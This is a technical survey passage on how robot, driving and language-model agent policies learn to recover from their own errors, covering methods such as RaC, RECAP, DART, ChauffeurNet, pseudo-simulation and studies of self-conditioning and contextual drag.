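In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied what the operator should do after taking over. In ordinary HG-DAgger, operators mostly continue the task from wherever the robot is. Under RaC, they first return the robot to a familiar position, such as one where the hanger is held clear of the shirt, and then complete the current step from there. The episode ends when the takeover does, because later steps would otherwise start from states produced by a mixture of human and robot control. A colored overlay on the operator's screen shows where the grippers spent their time in the original demonstrations,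 so the operator can see where to return the robot.

Backing off should be easier to learn than finishing a delicate step from an awkward position, because the robot can start a new attempt from many positions, while only a few count as success. A robot that can always back off also gets several tries. If each attempt at inserting a hanger succeeds 60 percent of the time, three attempts raise the chance of success to 94 percent, provided that failed attempts do no damage and don't share a cause.

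Ordinary data contain few examples of backing off. Hu and colleagues examined a 1 percent sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in 3.7 percent of episodes. Without the researchers' rule, expert takeovers had three to ten times as many frames of pushing on as of backing off, and the imbalance grew in later rounds. With the rule, the ratio stayed between one and two.

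A two-armed robot trained this way hung up shirts in 78.3 percent of 60 trials after five hours of data. An earlier system reached 75 percent on a nearly identical task with 5,345 demonstrations, or roughly 89 hours. Sixty trials are too few to distinguish the two success rates, so the gain is in needing less data. The robots and networks also differed, so the comparison between laboratories is loose. In a direct comparison on the same robot, RaC needed at most half as much data as training on complete demonstrations, and it consistently beat HG-DAgger. In a simulated assembly task, ending the episode after each takeover also gave better results than letting it continue.

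Hu and colleagues also report that the average number of recoveries per successful run rose with the success rate over successive rounds of training. They compare this to language models that do better when they reason for longer. But later policies had also trained on more data of every kind, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the recoveries.

The test trials began with new arrangements of shirt and hanger, not with failures. Retrying may still help with unfamiliar failures, because the same backward movement can undo many different errors and the robot need not know which one occurred. It can't help when backing off leaves the damage in place, as when a burger has fallen off the spatula onto the floor. This is the irreversible case, in which u is large.

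### Adding the robot's own experience

DAgger's theory treats the expert's labels as the ideal to copy, but Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence found human corrections less dependable. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, they point out that taking over from the robot disrupts the task and that even skilled operators correct inconsistently. Operators can show a robot how to avoid a large mistake, but they can hardly improve subtle qualities such as its speed.

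Their method, RECAP, therefore combines takeovers with reinforcement learning on the robot's own runs. It trains a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, in three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task many times, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
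2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a very bad score for runs that fail. A sudden worsening of the prediction points to a mistake.
3. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with a text label for each action that states whether it improved the prediction enough. Human corrections always get the positive label. In use, the policy receives the positive label as an input and so produces the better kind of action.

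Like DAgger, RECAP keeps the data from all rounds. It also restarts training from the original pretrained network in each round, which Amin and colleagues found useful against gradual drift.

Training on both the robot's own experience and the corrections roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled successes per hour on the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso. Success exceeded 90 percent on most tasks. For assembling cardboard boxes, each of two rounds used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers. The final policy folded and labeled the box within ten minutes about 90 percent of the time, and most of its failures happened because time ran out.

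These results don't isolate the effect of the corrections. The box task used both kinds of data, but on a simpler task, folding T-shirts and shorts, the policy still improved to more than 90 percent success using only the robot's own runs. Amin and colleagues also targeted one error. They laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold it incorrectly, and required the collar to end up centered and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without any human correction, the policy succeeded 97 percent of the time.

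That is strong evidence that practice can remove a known failure, but weak evidence that it can remove unknown ones, because the test used the same shirt and starting position as the training. Success also depended on the policy getting the fold right at least some of the time, since RECAP explores only through operators' interventions and variation in the policy's own actions.

### Replacing the human teacher

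If expert time is the bottleneck, another AI system can take the expert's place. In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision*, Zhang (2026) used a general multimodal model, gpt-6.1-sol, to teach a smaller robot policy, the student, in simulation. The teacher looks at camera images, writes short programs, moves the arm and checks the result. It is much too slow to run the robot in normal use, so the aim is to transfer its corrections to the student.

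The procedure starts from the student's failed runs. A model reviews each recording and picks a state where a correction is still possible, citing what was visible by that moment. The simulator returns to this state and the teacher makes the correction, for example by grasping the bowl the student missed. The student then takes over as a test. If it makes no progress within 60 actions, or loses that progress within the next ten, the simulator goes back to the end of the teacher's demonstration and the teacher continues from there. The length of each correction thus depends on what the student can already do. Finally, a model grades every teacher action, and only unbroken stretches of good actions become training data.

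Zhang tested the idea with two student policies. One copy of each policy trained for 2,000 more steps on the original demonstrations, and another trained for as many steps on a mixture that included the corrections.

| Student and task | Before | More training, original data | More training, with corrections | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
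| π0, ten household tasks | 77 of 100 | 78 of 100 | 88 of 100 | 18 | 8 |
| Small recurrent network, moving a can | 91 of 130 | 102 of 130 | 112 of 130 | 16 | 6 |

The last two columns compare the two ways of continuing the training. For the household tasks, 27 repaired runs supplied only about 4 percent of the training examples. The evidence for a benefit is modest. If the corrections had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 7.5 percent of the time for π0 (p = 0.0755) and about 5 percent of the time for the can task. Each comparison used a single training run, and the 100 household scenes had also been used to choose the starting version of the student. The second experiment used an earlier form of the method, in which the teacher could read object positions from the simulator, a failed test by the student did not lead to a longer correction,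 and the training data were not limited to unbroken stretches of well-graded actions.

The student improved in scenes that had supplied no corrections, so it did not merely memorize repairs for particular layouts. It is unknown whether it can now handle a kind of failure absent from the 27 repairs. All test runs began from normal starting positions, and Zhang treats overall success and recovery from a given failure as separate outcomes. A test on a fixed set of withheld failure states is planned, as is a comparison to show whether repeated rounds of correction help, since each student has had only one. Adding corrections to a working system also risks losing existing successes, as about one scene was lost for every two or three gained.

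### Generating recoveries before any failure

Some failures happen too fast for any teacher to step in. When a two-armed robot flips a large cardboard box, the decisive movement takes less than half a second. Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, therefore generate recoveries in a simulator from a single human demonstration, without running a learner at all. Their method, PGDG, does the following:

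1. It varies the position of the object and adapts the demonstrated movement to it.
2. It alters the planned movement at random, simulates the whole attempt, and keeps only the attempts that still succeed.
3. It favors successful attempts that strayed a moderate distance from the demonstration. Very small deviations teach nothing new, and the largest ones are barely recoverable.
4. It removes near-duplicates and shifts the random changes toward those that produced useful recoveries, then repeats the process for five rounds.
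5. At the riskiest remaining states, it searches for a better short sequence of actions and checks that the full attempt still succeeds.

The table compares policies trained on these data with policies trained only on data from the first step. ACT is a policy trained from scratch for each task, and GR00T is a large pretrained robot model that the team adapted.

| Task | ACT, varied positions only | ACT, PGDG | GR00T, varied positions only | GR00T, PGDG |
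|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate box, roll | 45% | 78% | 45% | 72.5% |
| Rotate box, pitch | 38% | 93% | 40% | 77.5% |
| Rotate box, yaw | 70% | 97% | 65% | 87.5% |
| Pass a bar between hands | 68% | 90% | 35% | 70% |

The gain was largest for the fast flip (pitch), where slightly early or late contact ruins the movement. On the real robot, success on this task rose from 35 to 82 percent over 40 trials. More data alone did not reliably help. When near-duplicates were not removed, the extra attempts clustered around a few stable solutions, and success was lower on all four tasks.

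PGDG generates the states in these data by randomly changing one demonstration, so it doesn't need to run a dangerous policy or wait for a rare failure. But it also uses no information about the errors a particular learner tends to make. The simulated tests drew object positions, weights and friction from the same ranges as the training data, so they measure recovery from familiar kinds of disturbance.

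The real-robot trials partly test the policies beyond those ranges. Real cardboard gives way and its edges round off under pressure, while the simulated box was rigid. The policy trained on recoveries handled this better than the other policy on all four tasks, so some of what it had learned carried over to contact conditions the simulator did not reproduce. Yet unexpected slipping, which Dai and colleagues attribute mainly to this mismatch, remained the most common cause of failure. They also note that the generated recoveries stay close to the original demonstration. The data contain many ways back to the demonstrated movement, but no other way to finish the task if the box slips too far for that movement to work.

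## Perturbed demonstrations in driving policies

Dai and colleagues' box-flipping robot learned from altered versions of a single demonstration. Driving researchers have used a similar method since 1990. They displace the car from the human's path, usually only in the data, and pair each displaced view with steering that leads back. This *perturbation augmentation* can produce thousands of recovery examples from a log that contains none, without running a half-trained policy on a public road.

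### From ALVINN to side cameras

ALVINN was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The version in Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) was trained on 1,200 computer-drawn images showing the road from many positions and angles. Each image was labeled with the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven meters ahead, so the training already included recoveries. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on real images while a person drove, and warned that the training would then also need to include examples of returning to the center after a mistake.

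Later accounts describe the failure in this warning as one that actually happened. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) write in *DART* that Pomerleau saw the van steer toward the edge of the road and fail to recover. The 1989 conference paper reports no such failure and describes the problem only as one to expect.

In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau reported that differences between synthetic road images and real roads often led to poor driving. For example, a network trained on gentle curves had trouble with a sharp one.

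Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) used displaced copies of real camera images to teach a driving network to recover from errors. Software turned each image into 14 additional views, shifted by up to 1.25 meters and rotated by up to 6 degrees. For each view, a simple rule chose the steering that would aim the van at the point the person had been driving toward. Five minutes of human driving at about 4 miles per hour were enough to train the network for one type of road, and it could then drive at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour.

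ALVINN could also forget how to handle curves if it trained only on the latest images, because a long straight road produces hundreds of similar ones. To prevent this, Pomerleau kept a store of 200 images and let each new image replace an old one with a similar steering direction, so that examples of sharp turns remained.

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) applied the method to a much larger network at NVIDIA. They mounted three cameras behind the windshield. The left and right cameras recorded roughly what the center camera would have seen if the car had been farther to one side. To simulate other shifts and all rotations, software warped the image from the nearest camera as if everything below the horizon were flat ground and everything above it were infinitely far away. This distorts cars, poles and buildings, but Bojarski and colleagues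 found that it did little harm to training.

"End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars" describes training a network on images from displaced viewpoints, each paired with steering that would bring the car back to the desired position and heading in two seconds. The right correction therefore depends on speed. To return from one meter off center in two seconds, a car moving at 30 meters per second has to point about one degree toward the center on average, compared with almost six degrees at 5 meters per second. The network received a single image and no speed reading, so it could infer the speed only from cues such as the type of road.

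After training on data from about 72 hours of driving, the network steered about 98 percent of the time on a typical trip in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns. It also drove ten miles of a divided highway without an intervention. Bojarski and colleagues did not report results for a network trained without the displaced images, so we can't tell how much those images contributed. Their simulator results are also weak evidence about recovery, because the simulator warped recorded frames by the same method as the training data and put the car back in its lane whenever it strayed more than a meter from the center.

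### Adding noise while the expert acts

Like the exploratory demonstrations of Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, DART adds random noise to the expert's commands. It trains the policy on the action the expert intended, without the noise. In a car, software would occasionally nudge the steering and record how the driver brought the car back. The driver demonstrates the return path, so no one has to invent a rule for it.

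The noise should resemble the learner's own errors, so that the demonstrations cover the states the learner will reach. Those errors are unknown until the learner has trained, so DART alternates between the two:

1. The expert gives some demonstrations with an initial level of noise.
2. The learner trains on them, and the system compares its actions with the expert's in the recorded states.
3. The system computes the covariance of the differences, which describes how large the errors are in each control and which controls err together.
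4. It scales this covariance to a guess of the final learner's total error, and the expert gives more demonstrations with the new noise. The learner then retrains on all the data.

If the learner's steering is typically off by two degrees and its braking is almost perfect, the noise will disturb the steering by about two degrees (before scaling) and the braking very little.

Laskey and colleagues also proved a bound on the harm from covariate shift. If the loss at each of T steps is between 0 and 1, the learner's total loss on its own runs differs from its total loss on the noisy demonstrations by at most T√(K/2). K is the KL divergence between the learner's distribution over runs and the noisy expert's. The bound is informative only if K is below 2, because the two losses can never differ by more than T. Without noise, K is infinite if the learner ever does something the expert never does.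 They show that adding noise makes K finite. This explains why some noise should help but not how much.

The DART experiments used simulated walking robots and a real grasping robot, not cars. In four simulated tasks, DART matched DAgger's performance. On the humanoid, the hardest task, it needed a third of DAgger's computing time. DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5 percent during data collection, whereas DAgger's runs collected 80 percent less reward than the expert's. Noise of the same size in every direction worked poorly.

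Four people demonstrated on the real robot how to push objects aside to reach a mustard bottle. Policies trained on ordinary demonstrations succeeded in 49 percent of trials, and those trained with DART succeeded in 79 percent. With the noise scale doubled, success was 72 percent, perhaps because the disturbances made the task too hard for the demonstrators.

The proof assumes that noise doesn't change how the expert acts, which may not hold for a person startled by a jerking steering wheel. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (Oh, Sasaki and colleagues, 2021) points out another assumption, that every state has one best action. If a driver sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a policy that averages the two will steer straight at it. Oh and colleagues combined noise with a policy that can represent several good actions, and tested the combination on a robot arm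 that could sweep boxes off a table in either order.

Noise in a real car also has to stay small. Waymo's *Learning to Drive*, a research post by the driverless-car company, explains that the company does not want its drivers to climb curbs or nearly crash to show a network how to recover. Those examples have to come from altered data.

### ChauffeurNet

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes Waymo's attempt to generate perturbed demonstrations. Its network receives a top-down drawing of the car's surroundings instead of camera images. Other software detects the surroundings and produces the drawing, which covers 80 by 80 meters and includes the lanes, traffic lights, intended route, other road users and the car's own recent path. The network predicts ten positions for the car over the next two seconds, and a controller turns them into steering and acceleration. Moving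 the car in such a drawing is easy and creates none of the distortions in NVIDIA's warped photographs.

The training data came from about 60 days of continuous driving, none of it on highways. Even with that much data, plain imitation was not enough. On a narrow street, for example, the car would get stuck behind a parked vehicle or hit it.

Bansal and colleagues created a perturbed example as follows:

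1. They took a stretch of recorded driving and kept its start and end fixed.
2. They moved the car's position at the midpoint by a random amount of up to 0.5 meters along each axis and turned its heading by up to π/3, or 60 degrees.
3. They fitted a smooth path through the start, the displaced point and the end.
4. They discarded paths that curved too sharply to be practical.
5. They trained the network to follow the rest of the path from the displaced point, and gave the example a tenth of the weight of a real one so that the network would not learn to drive in this disturbed way.

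Some of these paths run through other vehicles or over curbs. Bansal and colleagues kept them on purpose, because the recordings contain no real collisions from which the network could learn. They added a loss that measures the overlap between the car and other road users:

collision loss = (1/WH) × Σ B(x,y) × O(x,y)

W and H are the width and height of the picture in pixels, and the sum runs over all pixels. B is the network's estimated probability that its own car will cover a pixel at a future moment, and O is 1 where another road user will be and 0 elsewhere. A similar loss penalizes overlap with anything that isn't road. On ordinary recordings, these losses soon stop correcting the network, because once it roughly imitates the human driver, it predicts no collisions. The perturbed examples keep the losses useful throughout training.

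Perturbed demonstrations can also make the imitation and collision losses conflict. If a perturbed path runs through a parked car, the imitation loss pushes the network toward that path while the collision loss pushes it away. *Imitation dropout* resolves this by switching off the imitation loss for a random half of the training examples.

A separate measure, *past-motion dropout*, counters the habit of copying one's past actions by hiding the car's earlier positions in half of the examples.

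### Recovery and open-loop error

Bansal and colleagues tested five versions of the policy, starting with a plain imitator that used past-motion dropout but none of the other additions. In closed-loop simulation, all five followed lanes and stopped at signs and red lights without trouble. Their performance differed when the simulator placed the car off center on the approach to a curve, with various offsets, heading errors and speeds.

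| Version | Perturbed examples | Losses for collisions and leaving the road | Imitation loss | Recovered in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitator | No | No | Full | None |
| With perturbed examples | Yes | No | Full | Half |
| With added losses | Yes | Yes | Full | Half |
| With weaker imitation | Yes | Yes | Half weight | All |
| With imitation dropout | Yes | Yes | Off in half of examples | All |

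Perturbed examples alone were enough for recovery at the lower speeds. At higher speeds, the car also needed a training objective that gave less weight to imitation relative to avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Twenty successes with no failures are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent. The scenarios tested the same kind of displacement as the training examples, so they provide little evidence about recovery from other kinds of trouble.

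No version was best at everything. When a parked car blocked part of the road, the version with imitation dropout collided in 10 percent of scenarios and the others in about half. Some of those collisions may have been unavoidable, because the car approached very fast. But the same version twice tried to pass a slow vehicle too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road. The version with weaker imitation handled those cases better.

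The open-loop tests gave the opposite result. On 10,000 ordinary recorded examples, the plain imitator predicted the human's path more closely than the version with imitation dropout did. An engineer who relied on this score would have picked the one policy that never recovered. On perturbed examples, the plain imitator had a larger error than the version trained on such examples. Much of the problem with the ordinary score therefore comes from the states on which it is measured. An open-loop test on displaced states can reveal that a policy hasn't learned to recover, though it still can't show whether small errors add up over a drive.

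Waymo also had ChauffeurNet drive a minivan on a private test track, where it followed a curved lane and handled stop signs and turns. ChauffeurNet did not become the planner in Waymo's cars, which in 2018 combined machine learning with explicit reasoning. Bansal and colleagues considered it not yet fully competitive with conventional planning methods. They expected that handling rare situations and close interactions with other drivers would require exploration in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning.

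### Who supplies the correct action

When software moves a car away from its demonstrated position, nobody has demonstrated what to do next. Most projects have used a geometric rule to decide on the correct action.

| Method | Sideways displacement | Change of heading | Source of the correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALVINN, 1990 | Up to 1.25 m | Up to 6° | Rule: aim at the point the driver was heading for |
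| NVIDIA, 2016 | Random, with twice the spread of human driving | Random, with twice the spread of human driving | Rule: return within two seconds |
| DART, 2017 | Whatever the noise produces | Whatever the noise produces | The expert's own response |
| ChauffeurNet, 2018 | Up to 0.5 m along each axis | Up to 60° | Rule: follow a smooth curve back to the recorded path |

These rules assume that the car should still return to the human's path and that the way back is clear. Both assumptions are almost always true when the car is half a meter off center on an empty road. They may be false if the car has drifted in front of an overtaking motorcycle, or if the road is too icy for the prescribed curve. ChauffeurNet's collision loss helps with the motorcycle by penalizing paths that lead to a collision, but it doesn't supply a safe alternative.

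The range of displacements used in training also matters. A car one meter off center is outside ChauffeurNet's usual training range but inside ALVINN's. Engineers can't widen the range indefinitely, because larger displacements distort the images more and make the recorded path a less reliable guide.

Small geometric shifts also leave out much of what makes recovery hard. Other drivers react to a car that drifts toward them, perhaps by braking or moving over, but in an altered recording they carry on as before. Faults change how the car responds. If the steering motor reacts late, the view may be the same as in a perturbed example while the correct steering command is different. Blocked roads make the recorded path wrong. If a construction crew has closed the lane since the recording, a policy that has learned to return to the middle of the lane will steer toward the cones.

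### Shortcuts back to the lane

A policy can also learn to return to its lane by relying on something other than the lane. Pomerleau found an early case on a dirt road with a ditch along the right side. The network drove well in the direction it had trained in, but swerved from side to side in the opposite direction. It had relied mainly on the ditch, which was now on the left. Training on shifted images could not have corrected this, because the ditch shifted with the road in every image.

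Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, found a more modern shortcut in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The best imitation-trained policies there seldom strayed from their routes, even though they had trained on fixed recordings without displaced views. These policies received *target points*, lane-center map positions about 30 meters apart. Because the expert always drove through these points, the policies had learned to steer toward the next one. Reaching each point corrected the errors made since the last.

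To test this explanation, Jaeger and colleagues retrained a policy called TransFuser with simple commands such as "turn right" in place of target points. The share of the route it completed fell from 84 to 56 percent, and it left the route 0.86 times per kilometer, up from zero. The version with commands still completed only 54 percent of the route when they added shifted and rotated views. When they forced cars with target points out of their lane, the planned path bent toward the nearest target point.

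Steering toward the target point works well when the point is close and the road is straight. If the next point lies around a corner, the car may cut the corner and drive into the opposing lane. The policy also depends on an accurate map, so if a lane has moved since it was mapped, the car would steer the wrong way.

The network's design had encouraged the shortcut. TransFuser averaged information about its surroundings into a single summary before planning a path, which made it hard to use the layout of the road. Jaeger and colleagues replaced the averaging with a component that preserves spatial information. Collisions with fixed objects, which in CARLA stand only outside the lanes, fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometer. Training with shifted and rotated views then reduced them to 0.10. These views helped much more in this network than in the version with commands, but the two comparisons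 also differed in whether the network received target points, so the reason is unclear.

### Training in closed loop

Each perturbed example trains the network to make a single prediction, a way back from one displaced view. On the road, an imperfect correction leads to another unfamiliar view, from which the network must correct again.

*Closed-loop training* lets the policy drive during training. In *closed-loop fine-tuning*, a policy first learns from recordings and then drives in a simulator that shows it the view from wherever it has gone. Training adjusts the policy in the states it reaches, either toward a path that returns to the human's or toward actions that earn more reward. The comma.ai policy that Goff, Hogan and colleagues described in 2025 learned to drive in simulators built from real recordings. One warped recorded images, and the other used a *world model*, a network that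 generates the next camera images. Closed-loop training shares the main advantage of DAgger, which is that the learner's own errors determine which states it practices. However, if the simulator shows an unrealistic view after a large deviation, the policy will learn the wrong response to that deviation.

The behavior of other drivers is harder to reproduce. In 2018, Waymo said it had not used reinforcement learning because that would have required accurate models of how other drivers, pedestrians and cyclists behave. Waymo suggested that ChauffeurNet itself could control the other cars in later simulations.

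Self-play extends this by having copies of the learning policy control all the cars. If one car drifts, the others respond, so each car's mistakes disturb its neighbors. Early in training, this produces near-collisions that no company would stage on a real road.

A careful driving policy that trains among copies of itself will seldom meet a wrong-way driver or a truck that sheds its load, just as KataGo seldom saw large rings of stones in self-play. The copies may also adopt habits that work only among themselves, such as merging into tiny gaps because the other car always brakes. Mixing in other kinds of drivers or starting some episodes in dangerous situations should help, as practicing from one another's states helped the walking robots.

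### Scoring recovery from displaced views

Full closed-loop simulation is expensive when a policy uses camera images, because the simulator has to render every new view during the test. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, propose a compromise that prepares displaced views in advance. It works in two stages:

1. The policy receives a real recorded scene and plans the next four seconds. A simple simulation carries out the plan, with other vehicles that react, and scores it for collisions, staying on the road, progress and similar criteria.
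2. The policy then plans from several artificial views near the place where the human driver was after those four seconds. These views lie up to two meters to either side and at various distances along the road. The test scores each plan in the same way.

To create the views, Cao and colleagues used *Gaussian splatting*, which reconstructs a recorded scene as a cloud of soft colored blobs that software can draw from new positions. The second-stage score is a weighted average that gives the most weight to views close to where the policy's first plan ended. A view at distance d from that endpoint has a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), with σ² = 0.1. The final score is the product of the two stages' scores.

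Across 83 planners, scores from this method explained about 80 percent of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70 percent for the best one-stage test. The average distance from the human's path, a standard open-loop measure, was almost unrelated to closed-loop scores. The method also required a sixth as many interactions with the simulated environment. But the planners in this comparison received exact information about the road and other vehicles instead of camera images, so the result doesn't show how well the artificial views substitute for real ones.

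The test covers mild deviations better than real failures because Cao and colleagues removed starting points where the car was off the road, in a collision, facing the wrong way or running a red light. They also matched each displaced car to a plausible human motion, with a heading within 20 degrees of the expert's.

The weights narrow the test further. If distances are in meters, a view one meter from the end of the policy's plan gets less than 1 percent of the weight of a view at that point. Cao and colleagues chose these weights to keep improbable states from dominating the score, which makes sense for predicting average performance. But whenever closer views are available, the score barely measures recovery from rare, large errors. To measure that recovery, a tester could use the same views and report the results for each displacement separately.

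### Waymo's freeway incidents

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had already restricted the company after similar incidents on May 18, but the problem continued despite Waymo's corrective steps. Another car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere in the United States but continued service on city streets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) notes that the company had offered freeway driving in five areas.

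Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The freeway incidents are compatible with that record, because a car that enters a closure without hitting anyone isn't counted as an injury crash, and an average over all driving is a poor measure of how the cars handle one uncommon situation.

Training on shifted camera views doesn't prepare a policy for a construction closure, but no published account appears to link the incidents at such closures to gaps in the cars' training data. An outdated map, late detection of the cones or a flaw in the planning software could have caused the same behavior.

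## What language-model agents learn from errors

Engineers can displace a car in a recording because a few numbers describe its position. The state of a language-model agent is harder to describe. A coding agent fixing a bug, for example, has a language model as its policy. At each turn, the model writes some reasoning and an action, such as a command that opens a file or runs a test. Part of the state is the condition of the files, though for other agents it may be the condition of a web page or a customer's account. The rest is the *context*, which is the conversation so far, made up of the task, the agent's earlier reasoning and actions, and the output of every command. The model reads the whole context before it acts, so a wrong edit changes both the file and the text that guides the next action.

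Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured covariate shift between two coding agents and the expert, a stronger model whose runs the agents had learned to copy. At each turn, they converted the conversations into vectors and computed the distance between the agents' distribution and the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. Some of this drift may be harmless, since two programmers can fix the same bug by different routes.

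### Training on correct text

A language model learns by predicting each *token*, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. During training, those earlier tokens come from an existing text, even where the model would have written something else. In use, the model continues from its own output. This mismatch, called *exposure bias*, is the covariate shift of behavior cloning at the scale of single tokens. Log loss can keep errors rare over long texts, but it doesn't ensure that the model copes well after one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points to a 2015 proposal by Ranzato and colleagues to train language models with reinforcement learning, so that they would learn to correct mistakes in their own output.

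Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an agent, often brings the problem back. Commonly, a stronger model attempts many tasks, and a smaller model learns to copy the runs that passed a final check. This discards the failed runs, and the successful ones contain few failed actions. In *Trajectory2Gym*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 34,772 candidate runs for training tool-using agents. Only 10 percent contained a decision, made after a real error, that was suitable for training.

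Selecting training runs by their final result can also let bad habits into the data. Lauffer and colleagues found runs that passed every test although the agent had repeated one action three times in a row or issued at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. Such runs made up about 8 percent of the data for their smaller agent. Before training on this data, the agent solved 13.3 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems. Training lowered that to 11 percent when these runs were included and raised it to 17 percent when they were removed.

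### Failed actions that stay in the context

A failed command and its error message stay in a language-model agent's context even if the failure changed nothing else, whereas a car's camera view looks normal again once the car has steered back to the middle of its lane. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of the context that such material takes up, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agent succeeded in 40.1 percent of runs without errors, but in only 6.7 percent of runs where failed actions and error messages filled at least 40 percent of the context.

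That comparison can't show whether the old errors caused harm, because hard tasks cause both errors and failure. So Wang and colleagues paused runs a quarter or half of the way through and edited copies of the history. In some copies they inserted failed actions with their error messages, in others they inserted the same number of neutral turns of equal length, and in others they deleted the latest real failures. The household and the number of remaining actions stayed the same. The table shows the change in success compared with the unedited history, in percentage points.

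| Edit to the history | A quarter of the way through | Halfway through |
|---|---|---|
| Insert 1 failed turn | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| Insert 2 failed turns | −5.7 | −6.0 |
| Insert 3 failed turns | −8.2 | −8.8 |
| Insert 1 neutral turn | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Insert 2 neutral turns | −3.8 | −3.0 |
| Insert 3 neutral turns | −5.6 | −5.9 |
| Delete 1 failed turn | +2.5 | +2.0 |
| Delete 2 failed turns | +20.0 | +13.6 |

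Inserting failed turns lowered performance by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than inserting neutral ones. With three insertions, about two thirds of the drop came from the extra length alone. Deletion had a much larger effect when it removed two failures, but it also shortened the context, and the runs with two failures to delete were a different group from those with one. Many of the runs with two failures may have been stuck repeating an invalid action, in which case the deletion broke the loop. Three repetitions of the edits at the earlier point gave similar results. The experiment tested only one small model in one environment.

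Deleting failed attempts from an agent's record is also riskier outside a simulation. If a payment request times out after the money has moved, an agent with no record of the attempt may pay twice.

Sinha and colleagues isolated a related effect with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. On each turn, the model gets a word and adds its number to a running sum. A model with 99 percent accuracy on every turn would complete 15 turns without a mistake 86 percent of the time. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of a flawless run fell below 50 percent within 15 turns.

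To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an update as correct if it followed from the previous sum, even when that sum was wrong. Very large models were nearly perfect after an error-free history, so context length was not the problem for them, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*, and it resembles the problem of the car that keeps braking because it braked a moment ago. Their explanation is that models learn to produce likely continuations, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

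Removing old turns from the context reduced the effect. The old turns could be removed because the task requires only the latest sum, whereas a coding agent may need something it read 40 turns earlier. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed agent runs and judged that about 20 percent of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33 percent on a shopping simulation and 48 percent on ALFWorld. These are rough estimates, because nobody reran the failures with a corrected history.

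### What newer models already handle

Language models should recover from errors more easily than a lane-keeping network, for three reasons. First, the text they initially learn from includes bug reports followed by fixes and forum threads that explain error messages, so a model can learn what "file not found" means even if its agent training contained no failed commands. Second, reasoning models often check a step and go back in the long chains of thought they write before answering. Third, reinforcement learning trains agents on their own attempts, including the bad ones.

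Language models are familiar with common, visible errors, and reasoning can stop them from copying their own mistakes, which explains away part of the gap. In the running-sum task, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Their reasoning never referred to those answers.

An agent often can't ignore its earlier work in this way, because it has to build on that work. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models problems that each came with one or two incorrect solutions, mostly written by other models, and told them to check each solution before writing a new one. The table shows the results for 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 answers per problem. The researchers chose problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

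| Model | Correct without a draft | Correct with one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% |

Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In a number puzzle where the structure of solutions could be compared, the new attempts still resembled the wrong draft more than attempts made without a draft did. When the models had themselves judged the draft incorrect, the Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than without a draft, while GPT-OSS-20B remained far worse. The strongest models lost little accuracy, and newer ones may lose less. The problem therefore seems most serious for the small, cheap models that companies might use for long routine jobs.

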